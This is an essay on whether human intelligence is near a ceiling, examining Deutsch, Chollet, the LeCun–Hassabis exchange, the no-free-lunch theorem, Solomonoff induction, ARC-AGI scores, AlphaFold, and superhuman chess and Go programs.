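People have extended their memory without surgery for thousands of years. Deutsch quotes a remark he attributes to Einstein, "My pencil and I are more clever than I", and argues that computers help us in the same way. Pencil and paper certainly add storage, but it is less clear whether they also enlarge working memory.

Most people can't multiply 347 by 86 in their heads, because they lose track of the intermediate results. On paper they write down 2,082 and 27,760, add them, and get 29,842. Writing the results down helps because the task splits into steps that each involve only a few digits. It would help less with a problem that people had to grasp all at once.

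In 2005 the psychologist Graeme Halford and his collaborators tested problems of this kind by asking people to interpret charts that showed how several variables affected one another. Accuracy fell when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five the participants did no better than chance, although all the information was in front of them. The experiment suggests that having information written down does not help much if a person can relate only a few items at a time.

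People get around the limit on working memory with notation. A mathematician can write a list of a thousand numbers as one letter and then think about how two such lists are related. External tools can turn many items into one, much as training does for chess masters. But someone first has to find a useful way to group the items, and that may depend on seeing a pattern across more of them than a person can consider at once. A machine with a larger working memory could have an advantage in finding such groupings. Deutsch would answer that people could add the same memory to their brains. He'd be right in principle, but a notebook doesn't add working memory.

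### Truths that may be closed to us

Some philosophers think that no amount of added speed or memory would be enough. The astronomer Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. The linguist Noam Chomsky divides open questions into problems, which people can investigate with the concepts they have, and mysteries, which may be permanently out of reach. He observes that rats can learn many mazes, but not one that requires a turn at every prime number. He thinks a mind's inborn structure makes it good at some things and bad at others, so people, as biological creatures, should expect to have limits too.

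The philosopher Colin McGinn made the idea more exact in 1989. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. He thought that the human mind is closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. He argued that we know consciousness by looking inward, where we can't observe neurons. We learn about neurons through the senses, which show us only things in space, and consciousness doesn't look like any arrangement of those. He concluded that neither source could give us the concept that connects consciousness to neurons.

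Deutsch argues that if people lack only speed or memory, they can make up for it with computers. He thinks the claim that they lack something else amounts to saying that the world isn't explicable, which he likens to an appeal to the supernatural. Anyone willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, he writes, might as well have kept the myth of Persephone.

But something can be explicable to someone without being explicable to us. A chimpanzee that reasoned as Deutsch does would conclude that quantum theory is supernatural. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees cannot reason this way, and that being able to ask what one can't understand is a sign of having crossed the threshold. Perhaps it is, but it seems possible to ask a question without being able to understand its answer, as children often do.

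His better reply, he told Patel, is that anyone who claims something is impossible has to explain why. Otherwise the claim is no better than the theory that a robot replaced Patel a minute ago and will recite prepared sentences until the interview ends. Deutsch accepts limits that come with an explanation. For example, mathematicians have shown why some mathematical statements can't be proved or refuted. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that no computer could evaluate, he says, we could write it as f(x) and understand its properties.

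Rees's analogy with chimpanzees hardly meets this standard. McGinn's argument comes closer, because he describes the faculties people use to form concepts and explains why he thinks they fall short. But scientists often form concepts of things they can neither see nor feel, such as quantum fields, which weakens his argument. Nobody on either side can give an example of an explanation that is closed to people, because anyone who could state and follow it would have shown that it was open.

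Even if a question were closed to human minds, machines would not necessarily do better, because a machine that learned to form concepts from human writing might have the same blind spot.

### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025) quotes his reason, which is that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many we can't imagine.

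Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in what it learns, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described both brains and today's large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines".

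Hassabis's claim is close to Deutsch's first premise and has the same weakness. It is about what a brain could learn with unlimited resources, whereas LeCun was talking about what people can do with the resources they have. Unlike Deutsch, Hassabis didn't infer that machines could add only speed and memory.

They also disagreed about chess. LeCun said that people "suck" at it because they explore possible moves too slowly and can't remember enough of them. Hassabis found it amazing that a brain evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all. Oddly, LeCun's explanation fits Deutsch's argument. If people play worse than chess programs only because they search slowly and remember too little, then the programs' only advantages are speed and memory.

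LeCun repeated his view at a summit in India two months later. He said computer science shows that people are terrible at route planning, chess and solving equations, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. These, too, are tasks where computers gain a lot from speed and memory.

### No free lunch

Hassabis's remark about specialisation referred to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. Roughly, no learning method is better than any other on average across all possible problems.

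If mushrooms differ only in whether they have a red cap, a ring and spots, there are eight kinds. Suppose a forager has eaten six of them and wants to predict whether each of the other two is poisonous. There are four possible outcomes. If all four are equally likely, any prediction she makes will be right about both kinds in one outcome, about one kind in two outcomes, and about neither in the fourth. On average she will get one of the two right, and what she learned from the first six can't improve that.

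The same holds for any number m of unseen cases with yes-or-no answers:

average accuracy = (1/2^m) Σ C(m, k) · k/m = 1/2

Here k is the number of correct predictions, from 0 to m, and C(m, k) is the number of possible sets of answers that make exactly k predictions correct. The formula doesn't include the forager's method, so a brilliant scientist gets the same score as someone tossing a coin.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that the common reading of the theorem, that every problem needs its own specialised learner, depends on treating all possible problems as equally likely. Under that assumption, past data give no evidence about new cases. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations. Poisonous mushrooms, for instance, tend to resemble one another.

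Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested how much structure real problems share. Almost all random data are impossible to compress. The chance that a random string of bits can be reproduced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string is no more than about one in half a million. Real data compress easily, and neural networks seem to be biased towards simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks still learned patterns that held for new cases, although the images looked like nothing in nature. GPT-3 also gave higher probability to number sequences that simple formulas could generate, and this bias was stronger in larger versions.

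One learner can therefore do well on a wide range of real problems. This supports Hassabis's use of the word "general", but not a human-level ceiling. In a world with structure, some learners are better than others, and the theorem gives no reason to think people are among the best possible.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Two months after the exchange, LeCun and three co-authors developed his side of the dispute in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in evolution and badly to most others. They write that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, because writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult.

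They also argue, in reply to Hassabis, that even if brains are approximately universal, which they don't think is obvious, people have finite time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. We feel general, they write, "because we can't perceive our blind spots".

A rough calculation supports the point about fractions. A rule that gives an arbitrary yes or no to every combination of 50 yes-or-no inputs takes 2^50 bits to write down, or about 10^15. That is about twice the brain's storage capacity by Zheng and Meister's generous estimate, so no one could learn most rules of this kind. But a machine with a thousand times the brain's storage would have the same problem at 60 inputs. Nearly all of these rules are also patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. The argument shows that people aren't universal in practice, but it applies to every machine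 as well.

Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case about useful tasks. Planning problems can be intractable in the worst case, but a system that handles a narrower range can exploit its regularities to avoid much of the difficulty. Training one network on many tasks can also make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity. They conclude that a system built to fold both proteins and laundry probably won't match a protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts. However, Goldblum and colleagues point out that a few general designs have replaced many older programs written for single tasks. The two claims are compatible if the same design can produce different specialists.

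Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which could learn to exceed people at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they can't. They don't specify what counts as useful. Their definition assumes that machines can surpass people, but someone who thinks machines can add only speed and memory could still attribute each success to those two advantages.

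They would measure such a system by how quickly it acquires new skills, not by how many it already has. They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but reject his view that researchers should measure progress against human intelligence.

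## Chollet's argument that human intelligence is close to the optimum

François Chollet has a different reason from Deutsch's to expect little improvement on human intelligence. In a social media post that the blogger Alex Towell quotes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he describes intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", rather than a quantity that could always be greater. He writes that increasing it is less like "making the tower taller" than like "making the ball rounder", and a ball that is already nearly spherical can't get much rounder.

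In the passage Towell quotes, Chollet doesn't say how close human intelligence is to the optimum, but Towell takes him to mean that it is already close. Towell also reports that Chollet treats speed, working memory and perfect recall as separate from intelligence, and as "mostly things humans can also access through externalized cognitive tools". Chollet's conclusion is close to Deutsch's, but Deutsch doubts that there are any levels of understanding above ours, whereas Chollet can accept some as long as the remaining gain is small.

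### Intelligence as a ratio

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would let researchers compare machines with one another and with people. He settled on efficiency in acquiring skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is roughly

intelligence = average over tasks of G / (P + E)

Here G is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met, P is the knowledge it started with, and E is the experience it gained in training. The study notes *chollet general intelligence test* explain that if two systems do a task equally well, the one that began with less knowledge counts as more intelligent. Suppose two programs master the same unfamiliar game equally well, and P + E is 5 for one and 50 for the other. By this measure, the first is ten times as intelligent at that game.

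Such a ratio can have a maximum, because no learner can work out a rule from less information than it takes to single out that rule. For example, suppose a lamp has 20 switches, each of which may or may not be connected to it, and lights when an odd number of the connected switches are up. There are 2^20 (about a million) possible rules. Each look at the lamp answers one yes-or-no question, so no learner can be sure of finding the rule in fewer than 20 looks. A child could find it in 20 by raising one switch at a time.

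Now suppose that somebody else sets the switches at random and the learner can only watch. Each observation rules out about half of the wrong rules, so after 30 observations the chance that any wrong rule remains is about one in a thousand. Hardly anyone could find the right rule by looking at 30 rows of ups and downs, but a computer can find it in a fraction of a second with ordinary algebra, which a patient person could also do on paper. So people can reach the optimum in the first version of the game but, without the algebra, fall far short of it in the second.

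### The 2017 essay

Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* is about how fast intelligence can grow. He argued that minds develop together with bodies, surroundings and a culture, so nobody can make a mind vastly better by redesigning the brain alone. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the process "advances at a roughly linear pace". The essay doesn't support his later claim about an optimum, because intelligence could grow steadily forever without reaching a ceiling, or grow explosively and then stop at one.

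Chollet wrote in 2017 that "the intelligence of a human is specialized in the problem of being human." If so, people might be close to the optimum for human problems but far from it for others, which somewhat weakens his argument that human intelligence is close to the optimum.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that some minds are clearly more general than others, since people can function on the Moon and octopuses can't. To make the idea precise, he ranked four ways of predicting a series of coin tosses.

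The simplest always gives heads a 73 percent chance, which is ideal for one particular biased coin and for no other. Laplace's rule of succession learns the bias. After M heads and N tails, it puts the probability of another head at

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule estimates the chance of heads at 151/227, or about two-thirds. But it only counts heads and tails, so it can't detect patterns. If the tosses repeat HTT, its estimate settles at one-third, while a person sees the pattern almost immediately. Yudkowsky ranked people third. He ranked a method called Solomonoff induction first, and Towell takes this method to be Chollet's optimum.

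### The ideal learner

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed to predict data by considering every program that could have produced them. Short programs count for more than long ones:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

Here x is the data so far, the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the total weight of the programs that continue with a 0 to the weight of those that continue with a 1.

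The method learns fast. Suppose a program of 100 bits generates the data. That program starts with a weight of 2^(−100) and keeps it, because it is never wrong. The method makes a mistake only when at least half of the remaining weight belongs to programs that predicted the wrong symbol, and those programs are then eliminated. Each mistake therefore at least halves the total weight. Since the total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 2^(−100), the method makes at most 100 mistakes, even if the sequence goes on forever.

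The Legg–Hutter score extends the idea from predicting to acting, since it too gives more weight to tasks that a short program can generate. The weights add up to no more than 1, so if the reward in each task lies between 0 and 1, no agent can score more than 1. AIXI, the agent that reaches the highest possible score, uses Solomonoff's method to predict what will follow from each action.

No computer can calculate either quantity exactly. The Legg–Hutter score requires the length of the shortest program for each task. Suppose a program could find this length for any string of symbols. Someone could then write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose shortest program is longer than a million bits. But this second program would need only a few thousand bits, so the string it prints would have a short program, which is a contradiction. Solomonoff's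 method requires knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever print another symbol, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will run forever.

A real learner can only approximate the ideal, and for every real learner there is another that beats it on some problem. For any predictor that a computer can run, someone can write a program that runs the predictor and always prints the opposite of its prediction. The predictor will then be wrong every time, while a slightly longer predictor could get the whole sequence right. Legg proved in 2006 that, more generally, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Chollet could fairly reply that such sequences are contrived, that nobody needs to predict them, and that what matters is how close people are to the ideal on the problems that the world actually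 contains.

Intelligence could have an upper limit far above human ability, just as the speed of light is far above any sprinter's speed. Nobody can calculate how far people are from the top of the Legg–Hutter scale. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues have tried to build a practical test around an ideal predictor. He told Nautilus, in *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), that they used a theory of randomness to decide what such a system could predict. They found that some newer language models did worse than older ones. But Zenil defines superintelligence as flawless and therefore superhuman, which places people below the ideal without establishing how far below.

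### Measuring efficiency with unfamiliar games

The best evidence for Chollet's view is how little data people need to learn. Griffiths compared GPT-3's training text to more than 5,000 years of continuous speech, far more than any child hears. Evolution gives people a head start, but the genome limits how large it can be. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so it can pass on at most about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with thinking.

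Chollet built a test of this kind of efficiency, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. Chollet designed the test to require only knowledge close to what people are born with. Towell, who accepts that people learn very efficiently, reports that they score about 85 percent on ARC and that AI systems do much worse. The claim about AI systems is out of date. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, verified that Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on the original version.

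The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Under the rules ARC Prize published at the launch in March 2026, the score for each level depends on the number of actions:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 100 percent

Here a is the number of actions the machine took, and h is a human baseline, the second-lowest number of actions among first-time players. If the baseline is 10 actions, a machine that takes 20 gets 25 percent and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. People can solve all of the games, but the baseline is demanding enough that a typical person would score well below 100 percent.

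At the launch, the best language models scored about half a percent or less. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July. On 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its actions and manages what remains of earlier steps in its context, the text it can read at any one time. ARC Prize treats the lower score as the fair comparison because that harness is the same for every company's model. The other harness used features that OpenAI had designed for managing context.

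If GPT-6 Astra had been equally efficient on every level, 62.7 percent would mean that it took about 26 percent more actions than the baseline. A score of 99.9 percent means that it matched or beat the baseline on nearly every level. A machine that needed five actions where the best people needed ten would get 100 percent, the same as a machine that needed ten. The test can therefore show that a machine has reached the human level but not how far it exceeds that level, so a score that levels off at 100 percent is not evidence of a ceiling.

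GPT-6 Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 isn't evidence against an optimum near human intelligence either. The model now seems to learn unfamiliar games about as quickly as very good human players, but the benchmark counts only actions within the game. Chollet's ratio also includes everything the system knew and practised beforehand, and Astra began with far more text than anyone could read. If researchers counted that text as experience, its intelligence by Chollet's definition might still be far below ours.

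So people probably remain well ahead of today's machines in overall sample efficiency. But they could be far ahead of other learners and still be far from the optimum.

### Did AlphaFold need a larger working memory?

Towell's main objection to Chollet is that a notebook doesn't enlarge working memory. He argues that if a pattern involved 500 variables and didn't show up in any small group of them, people would miss it even with all 500 written down. The lamp with 20 switches is a small example. If six of the switches are connected and someone sets them all at random, watching any five reveals nothing about the lamp.

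Towell's example is protein folding. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, often several hundred, and its folded shape largely determines what it does. For half a century, biologists tried to predict a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. Towell argues that a protein's shape depends on thousands of interactions that can't be separated into small groups, and that AlphaFold succeeded by processing them all together, which no person could do.

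The way AlphaFold works only partly supports Chollet. The network keeps a record for every pair of amino acids in the chain, including information about how far apart they are likely to be. It improves these records by checking each pair against every possible third amino acid, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart. For a chain of 300 amino acids, this takes about 300 × 300 × 300, or 27 million, comparisons in each layer, and the main part of the network has 48 layers. At one comparison a second, a person would need about 41 years for a single pass through those layers.

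Each comparison involves only three amino acids, which anyone can hold in working memory. But every digital computation breaks down into steps that involve one or two bits, including any computation that a much better mind might perform, so the small size of the steps doesn't show whether a person could have seen the pattern. A defender of the ceiling therefore can't conclude from it that AlphaFold's advantage is only speed and storage. Evidence that nobody can describe AlphaFold's method at a level people can follow would help Towell's case, but the triangles are a partial description at that level.

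People can also solve some protein-folding problems using their own judgement, given the right tools. In 2011 players of the online game Foldit, most of them without training in biology, worked out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus in about three weeks, after scientists had failed for more than a decade. The software scored their attempts, and they judged by eye which parts looked wrong. Their success doesn't show that people could do what AlphaFold does for millions of proteins.

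AlphaFold is not evidence of better sample efficiency, because its designers trained it on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades. By Chollet's definition, it could be superhuman at predicting structures and still not very intelligent. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his similar complaint that enthusiasm for ever larger language models blurred the difference between memorised skill and general intelligence.

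Halford's experiment with charts supports Towell better than AlphaFold does, because it suggests that unaided human intelligence is noticeably short of the optimum even on some small problems. Chollet would have to answer that working memory doesn't count as intelligence. But if a larger working memory let a machine learn a rule from 30 examples when people needed 3,000, it would raise the ratio Chollet uses to define intelligence.

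### Where a ceiling could be

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, distinguishes capability from Chollet's version of intelligence, which is capability per unit of input. The input can be data, built-in knowledge or computation. Even if people were close to the best possible ratio, machines with more input could still be far more capable, just as a car with the best possible fuel economy goes further with a bigger tank. Ord studies what would happen if AI systems designed better AI systems. He expects the resulting growth to level off eventually, and he lists six places where it could.

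One limit is intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games against an opponent with a large enough advantage, and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. Another limit is the supply of resources. A mind that used a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but it would be a very long time before anyone could build it, since our galaxy has about 200 billion stars.

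Two of the limits apply only to particular technologies. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows (Landauer's limit leaves a lot of room), and the best possible neural network may be far worse than another kind of program running on the same hardware. Data could also be a limit, because the available training material leaves out much that people know but can't easily put into words. Progress could also stall early because of a weakness in the systems that started it.

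Chollet's bound is closest to a limit on intelligence per unit of resources. None of Ord's six limits has to lie at the human level, but the limit on data might be near it. A language model that learned mainly from human writing could stop improving around the level of the people who wrote it. Ord adds that much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. An observer might then think machines had reached the highest possible intelligence, when they had only run out of good material and feedback to learn from.

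### The tower and the ball can be the same object

Ord also warns that an apparent limit may depend on the choice of measure. Chess ratings are one of his examples. In the model behind the Elo system, each player has a strength s, and the odds that one player beats another, ignoring draws, are the ratio of their strengths. The rating is

Elo = 400 · log₁₀(s) + a constant

A program that gains 100 Elo points every year improves at a constant rate on the Elo scale. The same games show exponential improvement on a scale of playing strength, which is multiplied by about 1.8 every year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that went into it. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes this and objects that it assumes a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts of intelligence, and that nobody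 has shown such a scale exists.

A change of measure can even make a ceiling appear or disappear. Suppose a system gets a fraction r of its tasks right. The average number of tasks it completes for each failure is roughly

1 / (1 − r)

A system that succeeds at 99 percent of tasks completes 100 tasks per failure. At 99.9 percent it completes 1,000, and at 99.99 percent it completes 10,000. The number of tasks per failure grows tenfold at each step, while the percentage levels off just below 100, much as a ball can get only slightly rounder once it is almost a perfect sphere. Ord points out that tasks per failure can go to infinity when the system merely reaches 100 percent. He thinks the same could happen with METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, but the system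 might still lack creativity or sample efficiency.

Chollet treats the last gains toward the optimum as marginal, but their value depends on the task. Raising accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 percent hardly matters for a chatbot that recommends films. In a proof with a thousand steps, each of which has to be right, the same improvement at every step raises the chance of success from about 37 percent to about 90 percent. A mind slightly closer to the optimum at each step could therefore be much better at long pieces of work.

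Economic effects are a poor measure too. In Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, the economics blogger Noah Smith discusses why some people suggest that intelligence has diminishing returns: AI has improved so much, yet daily life has changed so little. He quotes Clifford Sosin, who thinks superintelligence has arrived and "turned out to be kind of incremental". But the writer Ruxandra Teslo blames bottlenecks such as governance, and if she is right, the slow effects are weak evidence of how much more intelligent a machine could be.

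### Machines larger than people

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 1 April 2017) parodies disputes like these with seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a human. One is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning, since nobody has specified whether it refers to height, weight or volume. Another is that people are already universally large, because anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair. A third is that a machine and a person together will always be larger than the machine alone.

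The joke about the chair resembles Deutsch's argument that people can add whatever a machine has, and the joke about measurement resembles the complaint that intelligence has no single scale. The parody is a fair warning that a vague concept doesn't stop one thing from greatly exceeding another. But no machine yet exceeds people by every ordinary measure of intelligence, as a lorry does by every ordinary measure of size. The seven proofs also don't parody Chollet's argument, because efficiency in learning has an optimum, at least for the lamp and its switches, and size does not.

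## Chess and Go programs that surpassed their teachers

Computers overtook the best chess players around 2000 and the best Go players in 2016. Researchers can count how many positions a program examines before each move, and they can switch this search off to see how well the program plays without it. Board games are therefore a good test of whether superhuman performance is only faster calculation.

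Calculating moves ahead helps a lot in chess. A player has about 30 legal moves each turn, so the next three moves by each side can go in about 30^6, or 729 million, ways. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, examined about 70 million positions a second in 2017, so it could have looked at all of them in about ten seconds. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position has around 250 legal moves, and the same search would take about 40 days at Stockfish's speed. A program must also judge the positions it reaches, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that nobody found rules of thumb good enough for this.

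### How AlphaGo picked its moves

To build AlphaGo, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from their games. A copy of this network then improved by playing against itself. A second network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position.

Both kinds of judgement guided a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations as branches from the current position. AlphaGo ran many simulations. In each one it started from the position on the board and repeatedly followed the move with the highest value of

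Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, P is the probability that the first network gave the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried it, N is the number that have passed through the position, and c is a constant. When a simulation reached a new position, AlphaGo estimated its value and updated the average for each move that had led there. When its time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

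The second term stops the search from looking only at moves that have done well so far. Suppose c is 1, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the search has run 10,000 simulations. If 8,000 of them have tried a move with a 40 percent probability, its bonus is 0.4 × 100/8,001, or about 0.005. An untried move with a 1 percent probability would have a bonus of 1, so the search would have tried it long before then.

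### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a black stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's white stones on the fourth. Players often make this kind of move one line lower. It pushes the opponent towards the edge, giving him some territory there in exchange for influence over the centre. On the fifth line it seemed to give away too much territory, and one of the commentators said he had thought it was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply.

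*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. In the version DeepMind had described that January, the network trained on human moves also supplied P, so such a low probability would have made the search less likely to explore the move. In the example above, the bonus for an untried move would be just 0.01. AlphaGo could end up choosing the move only because its other network, which had learned to predict what wins, rated the positions that followed highly.

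AlphaGo won the game. Hassabis has said that fighting in the lower left later spread across the board to the stone from move 37, which was in the right place to help. A single win doesn't show how much one move contributed, but professionals came to admire the move. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues call it "an exceptionally strong, novel idea" in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

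The probability is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can evidently also find moves that a model of human play rates as very unlikely. Two games later, Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had also given a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won his only game of the match.

### Learning without human games

A program that only imitates people would probably stop improving near their level, which is the limit on data that Ord describes. AlphaGo got past this limit partly through self-play, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It knew only the rules and started from random moves. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* recounts that in 2017 it won by 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a version that had defeated the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. After his defeat, Ke said that "not a single human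 has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating as 5,185 and notes that no human has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, a gap of 1,285 points means odds of about 1,600 to 1 in the program's favor in each game. Nobody can check this directly because people would lose practically every game, so the rating has to come from matches between programs.

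Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) with a program called AlphaZero. A single network produces both a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The program plays itself, using tree search to choose every move, and then adjusts the network to reduce

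(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here v is the network's predicted result and z is the actual result, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the player lost, the first term is 3.24 when the network predicted 0.8, but only 0.25 when it predicted −0.5. In the second term, p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and π(a) is the share of the search's simulations spent on that move. This term is large when the network gives a low probability to the moves that the search explored most.

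The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training the network to predict the search's choices therefore improves the network, and a better network improves the next search. This training requires only the rules and each game's final result, not a stronger player.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. During training it discovered the 12 most popular human openings. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can also be read from the network's internal activity, although it never saw a human game. People had apparently found much that was right about chess, but AlphaZero went beyond what they knew.

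AlphaZero trained on about 44 million games of chess, about 240 times as many as a person would play at ten games a day for fifty years. By Chollet's measure, which rates a system lower the more experience it needs to learn a skill, AlphaZero isn't very intelligent, however well it plays.

### Fewer positions, but not less computation

Silver and colleagues then matched the trained AlphaZero against Stockfish over 100 games, with a minute for each move. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million, nearly 900 times as many. If strength depended only on the number of positions examined, Stockfish should have won easily.

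Some chess programmers objected that the fixed minute per move and a small memory allowance had handicapped Stockfish. In 2018, DeepMind published a longer match under conditions closer to those of a tournament. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six, still searching at about a thousandth of Stockfish's speed.

But AlphaZero does much more calculation for each position. Its network has some 25 million adjustable values and applies nearly all of them at each of the 64 squares, which takes about 1.6 billion multiplications per position. At 80,000 positions a second, that is more than 10^14 multiplications a second. The match shows that judging fewer positions more carefully can beat judging many quickly, but not that AlphaZero won with less calculation.

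That figure is within the range Carlsmith considers plausible for a whole human brain. If he is right, AlphaZero's advantage over people may not come from raw computing power, although it uses all its power on the game and a brain cannot.

Stockfish, now the strongest chess program, has since combined its very fast search with learned judgement. Its developers added a small neural network for judging positions, designed to keep the search fast. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that on one widely used rating list in April 2026, Stockfish stood at 3,652 and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, at 3,444.

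### Chess without search

To separate judgement from search more completely, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built a program that never looks beyond the next move. They took the positions from 10 million games played on the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, with a twentieth of a second for each estimate. The roughly 15 billion estimates would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in most language models, to predict these estimates. The program plays the legal move that the transformer rates highest.

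The largest version reached a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level. It can't have memorised the moves, because almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has played before. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with a short search, although fewer than 2 percent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

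Against other programs, however, the program's rating was only 2,299, perhaps because programs punish occasional blunders that people miss, or because ratings from the two groups of players aren't comparable. The program could also fail to make progress in winning positions, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the program's top five moves when all five looked almost certain to win. The program did not surpass its teacher, which scored 2,713 against other programs.

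Search still makes these programs much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, AlphaZero was rated 1,992 when it only evaluated the position after each legal move, and 2,470 when it ran 400 simulations. Leela's ratings were 2,418 and 2,858. Each gain corresponds to odds of more than 12 to 1 in favor of the version with search. In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search, below the best humans, and 5,185 with it.

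This evidence partly supports LeCun's explanation that people play chess badly because they search slowly and remember too little. Learned judgement took these programs to roughly the level of strong human players, and search took them far beyond it. A grandmaster who could examine 80,000 positions a second would presumably also play at a superhuman level.

However, there is no sign that judgement stops improving at the grandmaster level. Leela's network without search was already stronger than the transformer, and newer ones are stronger still. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a network recognising a *fortress*, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break through. A program that relies on search may keep rating such a position as a win, because it counts its extra pieces and doesn't search far enough ahead to find that they are useless. The network found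 the only move that held the draw and correctly judged the position to be drawn.

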